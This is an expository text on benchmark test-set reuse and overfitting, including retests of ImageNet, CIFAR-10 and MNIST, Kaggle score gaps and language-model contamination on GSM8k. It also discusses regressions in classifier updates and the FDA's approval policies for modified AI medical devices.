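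Nakamura and colleagues ran a similar test on a codebook for finding discussions of an adversary's domestic politics. After they clarified it, agreement among the three human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But the coders were the researchers, and they relabelled the same 100 texts, so they may have agreed more partly because they had written the new rules. Even agreement among independent coders would not show that the rules capture the concept well. Nakamura and colleagues point out that everyone can easily apply a keyword-counting rule in the same way, but such a rule usually captures the concept poorly.

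## Retests of long-used benchmarks on new data

Tai and Li could keep their held-out reports sealed because one team controlled them. A benchmark is a public set of labelled examples on which researchers compare models, so no single team can keep it sealed. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the custom of splitting the data into a training set and a test set as "one simple trick". Research groups then test on the same examples for years, and each group knows which earlier ideas raised the score.

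Researchers can measure how much this inflates the scores by building a second test set with the same procedure as the first and running old and new models on both. If years of tuning had mostly fitted the models to the original examples, the later models would lose their lead on the new set. The main studies that do this date from 2019 and 2020. Their models are long outdated, but the studies cover far more tests on a single set than any one team would run.

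Benchmark researchers learn less from each test than developers do in a round of error correction. They typically change a model's design or training settings, retrain it on the same training data and check its test score. They don't usually read the misclassified test examples and write a fix for each one.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) retested two benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they collected photographs that people had uploaded to the website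 Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid online workers, following instructions close to the original ones, then picked out the photographs that showed the right object. The final set had 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
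| CIFAR-10: older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

But the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test set came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, an early deep network, stayed in 64th place. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Overfitting to the original test set would instead make the gains on the new set smaller than those on the original.

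The ratios slightly overstate the progress, because models make more errors on a harder set and so have more room to improve. Measured as the share of errors removed, progress was slightly smaller on the new images, but most of it carried over by either measure. Between ResNet-110 and the best CIFAR-10 model, errors fell by 75% on the original set and 70% on the new one. Between AlexNet and the best ImageNet model, they fell by 61% on the original set and 50% on the new one.

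### Overfitting or harder images

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts:

- **Adaptivity gap:** the original score minus the model's accuracy on all images of the original kind. This is overfitting to the test set.
- **Distribution gap:** the accuracy on all images of the original kind minus the accuracy on all images of the new kind. This is distribution shift.
- **Sampling error:** the luck of which new images ended up in the test set.

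With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about 1 point at most. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy on all images of the original kind, so overfitting can't be separated from distribution shift for a single model. Recht and colleagues therefore compared models of different ages. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have given them larger drops, but their drops were smaller. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison would not reveal overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

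The researchers also found direct evidence that the choice of images matters. At least ten workers had judged each photograph, and the share who accepted it is called its selection frequency. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| Images chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
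| Any with a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets for wrong labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between them. That is about the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. A team that tests on fresh examples could therefore mistake the effect of a slightly different selection procedure for a large loss or gain in accuracy.

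### The dispute over the ImageNet images

The main results came from the matched set because its average selection frequency was closest to the original images' 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the two sets were less closely matched than they appeared. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. An image that 60% of all workers would accept still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. The Flickr candidates included many such mediocre images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. Among images with eight votes, the new ones were therefore more likely to have received them by luck, which is another case of regression to the mean.

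To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder after all. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened the workers. When they repeated the original matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if their explanation is right.

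After a statistical correction for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) of the original 11.7 points remained, which leaves much less room for overfitting. Overfitting, other differences between the images or differences between the workers could explain the remaining points. The correction also lowered the transfer ratio from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), which removes the evidence that gains were larger on the new images. A ratio of about 1 still means that nearly all the progress carried over.

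The same bias can affect a team that builds its own new test set. If two or three people vote on each example and the team keeps only those with unanimous votes, some of the kept examples will be ambiguous ones on which the voters happened to agree. The team can estimate how many by collecting a second round of votes on the kept examples.

### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner retest would use examples that the benchmark's creators selected but never released. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) came close to this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had cropped, resized and centred the original scans, checking their reconstruction against the official training digits until almost all of them matched. They then rebuilt the missing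 50,000.

| Classifier | Error rate on the official 10,000 | Error rate on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose, by at most 0.41 percentage points. The relative increases ranged from 8% to 43%, which is enough for a researcher who cares about the last few errors to notice. The classifiers scored almost the same on rebuilt copies of the official 10,000 digits, so the reconstruction itself didn't cause the rise. The handwriting may have contributed, because almost half the official test digits came from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, and those digits are unusually clean.

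The order of the classifiers again stayed nearly the same. In the table, only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 changed places, and the difference between them is too small for either order to mean much. Yadav and Bottou explain the stable order by the advantage of paired comparisons. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170 on the same digits, with 40 errors that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. This difference would be significant at the 5% level even as one of 4,545 planned comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error for the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point. A test set that has been used many times can therefore still show which classifier is better after it has stopped giving a precise error rate.

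### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids the problem of matching new examples to old ones. Participants submit predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle divides into a public part and a private part, usually at random. They see only their public score until the competition ends, and the private score determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

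In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and the public score was about as likely to be higher as lower. The five exceptions all had unusual test sets. In one, the split between public and private examples wasn't random. In another, about 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples. Based on these results, the researchers tentatively suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

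Roelofs and colleagues found some overfitting when they looked more closely. They calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than they would be by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would cause. The effect was small, around 1 point among the top submissions, even though one competition had more than 35,000 submissions.

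Competition participants can still overfit if they try hard enough. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public ranking, but finished eighth in the final ranking.

### Why the effect was so small

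In the worst case, a test set could quickly become useless if researchers see every score on it. This doesn't happen, perhaps partly because researchers act only on clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Two other explanations concern the models and the categories.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. As with versions of one classifier, these shared errors make the models' scores correlated, so picking the highest score inflates it less than if the errors were unrelated. If every model had the average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation by more than a third.

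Similarity between models also lets researchers safely test more of them. The standard calculation for ImageNet's 50,000 test images allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, with at most a 5% risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the measured similarity allows about four times as many.

A score reveals less about each label when there are more categories. Ruling out one label reveals the right one if there are only two, but leaves 999 possibilities if there are 1,000. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that, in the worst case, the number of scores an attacker needs to inflate a result by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then attacked ImageNet, using an existing model to narrow each image down to its two most likely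 categories. After 5,000 scores, their best attack had inflated accuracy by about 3 points, which an honest researcher is unlikely to do by accident.

Most safety classifiers have only two labels, so they lack this second kind of protection.

### Language models that have seen the questions

Language models can overfit to a benchmark without anyone tuning them on it. They train on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers. This leakage, also called contamination, can inflate a score much more directly than tuning, because the model can reproduce answers from its training text.

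Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a new test set modelled on GSM8k, a public collection of school maths problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 problems without help from language models, matched them to GSM8k in number of steps and size of answers, and kept them private. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder.

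Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Most versions in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no loss. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that leakage was part of the cause, though the correlation was only moderate (r² = 0.36). Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

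Zhang and colleagues think that strong models do well on new problems even if they have seen the old ones, because they have learned the general skill. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems, and it seems unlikely that the company had removed the test questions from that model's training data alone. These tests date from mid-2024, when the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k, so they are weak evidence of how much leakage inflates the scores of today's models on harder benchmarks.

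Selective submission can also inflate scores. If a company privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that score will tend to be too high even without leakage, like the top score among several versions of a classifier. A parallel test set would show this inflation too, but not whether it came from selective submission or leakage. Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, and either cause could contribute to this.

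Leakage could also affect the experiments on prompts, since TREC and the other public datasets that Cui and colleagues used have been available for years. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 71.9% of the TREC questions right with the starting prompt, so it can't have been relying on memorized labels alone. Leakage is less of a concern for a classifier with a private codebook and private examples.

### A score compared with a list of errors

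These retests are reassuring about test sets that return only scores, but developers learn far more when they read the individual errors. A score on 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible values, so it contains at most about 13 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question). If a classifier is 90% accurate, the list of its errors can contain about 4,700 bits, as much as some 350 scores. Developers who also see the correct labels learn even more.

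The explanations for mild overfitting also don't apply when developers read the test errors and write repairs for them. Two versions of a classifier may agree on nearly all new examples, but they will differ on exactly the test examples that were repaired, and always in favour of the newer version. Having many categories doesn't limit overfitting either, because the developers can read the right answer. Access to the test errors added 22 points to Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay score, while Engstrom and colleagues estimate that almost ten years of tuning on ImageNet can account for only a few points.

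The retests support using a separate validation set over many rounds, as long as developers see only its scores. Those scores should be more reliable for choosing the better version than for measuring how good that version is. The set also has to be large. The benchmarks that held up well had thousands of test examples, while Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay validation set had 25. To measure the final error rate, developers still need fresh examples, selected the same way as the old ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and turning each into a validation set after use.

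## Updates to classifiers already in use

People and other software come to rely on a classifier's correct answers, so an update can cause trouble even if it lowers the overall error rate. Someone with a large photo collection, for example, would notice if a new version mislabelled pictures that the old one had labelled correctly. Owners and regulators therefore need to check every update for regressions as well as net gains.

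### When a provider replaces the model

Some classifiers consist of a prompt and a language model hosted by a provider. The provider may replace the model, which can change the classifier without any action by its owner. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured the effect on toxicity detection. They tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used four prompts, ranging from a one-line instruction to a detailed description of toxicity.

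Treating every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, usually by more than 5 points. Many of these pairs skip a version, but accuracy also fell in 16 of the 32 comparisons between successive versions.

Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Almost all the updates that raised accuracy also made some correct predictions wrong. In one case, accuracy on the comments rose by 7.7 points, but the new version got 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong.

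On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions, though these made up only 42.5% of the data. The updates therefore mostly made the detector miss toxic text it had previously caught. Such a loss would barely lower accuracy on the comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. One update raised accuracy on the comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on GitHub by 16.8. A general shift towards answering "non-toxic" would explain both changes.

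Updates also changed which prompt worked best. The detailed prompt classified the comments most accurately with the first four versions of the model. With the fifth, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 73.3%, while a prompt with two solved examples reached 82.0%. A team that has corrected its prompt over many rounds may therefore have to start again when the model changes. Tai and Li's rule for one model similarly made another perform worse.

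Updates to newer models also turn some correct answers into errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct answers with one prompt and 11.5% with another. With the first prompt, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct answers, but going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

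Owners can't find the regressions just by rechecking doubtful cases. In 63.8% of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a model answers can predict which correct answers an update will lose, and found none that works in general. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar examples, such as toxic remarks about code, and raising an alarm when a group's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. An alarm triggered by any one regression would go off at almost every update.

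### Training against regressions

Developers who train their own classifier can try to prevent regressions, which are examples the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon first measured how many occur when the same image classifier is trained twice on the same ImageNet data. The two versions had error rates of 30.2% and 30.3%, but on 6.4% of all test images the first version was right and the second was wrong. A team that retrains a classifier on corrected data should expect some regressions even if the corrections have no effect.

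Focal distillation adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's. The penalty is six times as large for examples that the old model got right, so the new model stays closest to the old one on those examples.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate and regressions, ordinary training | New error rate and regressions, focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
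| Same network and data | 30.2% | 30.3%, 6.4% | 30.5%, 2.4% |
| Twice as much data | about 28.5% | 23.7%, 4.0% | 24.8%, 2.9% |
| Larger network | 30.2% | 25.9%, 4.9% | 26.5%, 2.9% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500 | 19.3% | 23.7%, 8.1% | 25.1%, 7.4% |

The second row is the closest to a round of correction that adds training data. In that comparison, focal distillation prevented about 1.1 regressions per 100 images, but it also prevented about 2.4 repairs, so the final error rate was higher. This may suit an owner whose users notice every new mistake, but not one who only wants the fewest errors.

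Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced regressions to 1.7% without raising the error rate, but it takes about 16 times as much computation. Focal distillation helped least when the update added categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses that case by preserving the old categories' margins over their alternatives, but the model may then learn the new categories less well.

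### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse device

Regulators of medical software who tolerate no loss of performance in an update will block useful changes that improve one measure and slightly lower another. But if they allow a small loss each time, the losses can accumulate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this accumulation "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a new drug may need only to be not much worse than the last one approved.

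Suppose a diagnostic program has a sensitivity of 79% (the share of ill patients it detects, also called recall) and a specificity of 79% (the share of healthy people it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one measure and lowers the other by no more than 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable, but together they reduce both measures to 77.75%. A safety classifier could decline in the same way if its developers alternate between correcting missed harm and correcting false alarms.

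Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated 200 rounds of such proposals and statistically tested each new version against the latest approved one. On average, about nine updates passed, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to 72%. In a second simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the final sensitivity in both simulations. The results for specificity were almost the same.

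| Each new version must be acceptable compared with | Proposals that slowly get worse (original: 78.8%) | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate (original: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing new versions only with the original prevents a long decline below the starting point, but a device can still lose most of its later gains. Only the policy of comparing each new version with every previously approved version worked well in both simulations. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 time points to 0.2.

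The stricter policy delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under this policy, 77.1% when the test used only the latest version, and 79.0% when every update was accepted without testing.

### One hidden test set for many updates

These policies test updates on new patient data, which can be expensive to collect. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, four of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), studied how to reuse one hidden test set instead. After each test, the developer learns only whether the update passed.

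As in the earlier calculation for 20 rounds, the threshold has to allow for every version the developer might submit. With 15 tests, there are 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 possible versions. The standard method, a Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of ever approving a bad update equally among them. If the total risk is 10%, each version is allotted about 0.0003%, so only very clear improvements can pass.

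Feng, Pennello and colleagues made the tests less strict without increasing the total risk. When an update passes, its share of the risk goes to later tests. They also accounted for the correlation between versions, which makes the chance of at least one version passing by luck smaller than the sum of the separate chances. One of their methods accounts for this correlation among successive versions that failed since the last approval.

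In another method, the developer must describe an automatic update procedure in advance, such as retraining on all the data collected so far. The testing program tests these planned versions without revealing the results. The more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the less strict the tests can be.

A simulation tested the methods with 800 test examples and up to 15 tests. The developer kept retraining a model on new data, so most updates were improvements. After each approval, the next update had to show a larger gain over the original model, which also guards against bio-creep.

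| Method | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the risk | 2 |
| Passing on the risk after an approval | 4.5 |
| Also allowing for correlation between successive versions | 5 |
| Also allowing for correlation with planned versions | 5.5 |

Most of the increase came from passing on the risk, and allowing for correlation added at most one more update. The final model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with equal division.

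A second simulation tested protection against bad updates. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer used the pass-or-fail answers to search for changes that suited the 100 test examples by chance. Without a correction for repeated testing, at least one bad update passed in 75% of runs. By the end, AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the risk of passing a bad update to the intended 10%. Showing the developer only pass or fail is therefore not enough protection if each test uses the ordinary threshold.

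The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where a model predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The differences between methods were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

### What the FDA asks of test data

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to an AI device when first applying for approval. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The recommendations are not legally binding.

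In its December 2024 text, reissued in August 2025, FDA asks manufacturers to keep test data away from everyone who develops the device. It expects them to collect new data for changes that need training or testing, and to explain how they will supplement or replace old data so that the results represent current patients. FDA doesn't rule out reusing a test set, but it asks how manufacturers will prevent developers from learning too much about the data through repeated tests. It leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer.

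The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If each comparison allows a fixed drop in performance, a device that had improved for years could still lose that improvement through a series of small drops. An appendix contains a broader question about performance relative to "previously validated versions", which could reveal the loss if the manufacturer compares the new version with all of them.

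Under the plan FDA recommends, if a change misses its targets and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, say, a scanner was broken, but reading it loosely would bring back the bias that comes from testing until a version passes. In its guidance, FDA also asks about monitoring after release and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

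Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifetime. International regulators have issued final guidance on change plans for medical software in general, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

### The limits of watching a classifier in use

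Monitoring can show that something has gone wrong, but a change in the error rate after an update doesn't show what the update did, because the messages may have changed too. Suppose a filter misses 5% of open insults and 40% of coded ones, and coded insults make up 10% of all insults, so it misses 8.5% overall. An update then cuts the misses on coded insults to 30%, but in the same month their share doubles to 20%. The filter now misses 10% overall and appears to have got worse, but without the update it would have missed 12%. Running the old version on the same new messages would show the improvement.

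A general check for changes in the input can miss a shift that matters. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares online comments over time. The overall measure of change stayed below its alarm threshold, even though the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about 3 percentage points and the estimated risk of missing toxic comments rose by about 1 point. The study also suggests that retraining on risky and uncertain examples preserves detection of toxic text better than retraining on a general balanced sample.

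Changing conditions also weaken the safeguards against bio-creep. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if the distribution of the data stays the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, sensitivity averaged 68.7% under the strict policy, compared with 71.2% for a device that was never updated.

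Correct labels may arrive too late to guide the next update. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for cancer, for which the reference label is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A company that updates such a test every six months would release at least four more versions before it had complete results for the first. Some labels never arrive, partly because the test result influences which patients doctors examine further. Similarly, staff who review only the messages a content filter flags will find its false alarms but none of its misses.

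Outsiders know even less, because owners choose what to publish. Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that Perspective's scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the language models researchers were comparing.

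Medical devices have more public documentation, but the FDA lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets. It recommends that public summaries describe planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, and that product labelling describe the changes made. These recommendations don't cover changes that failed their tests, so outsiders can't tell from these documents how often attempted corrections fail.
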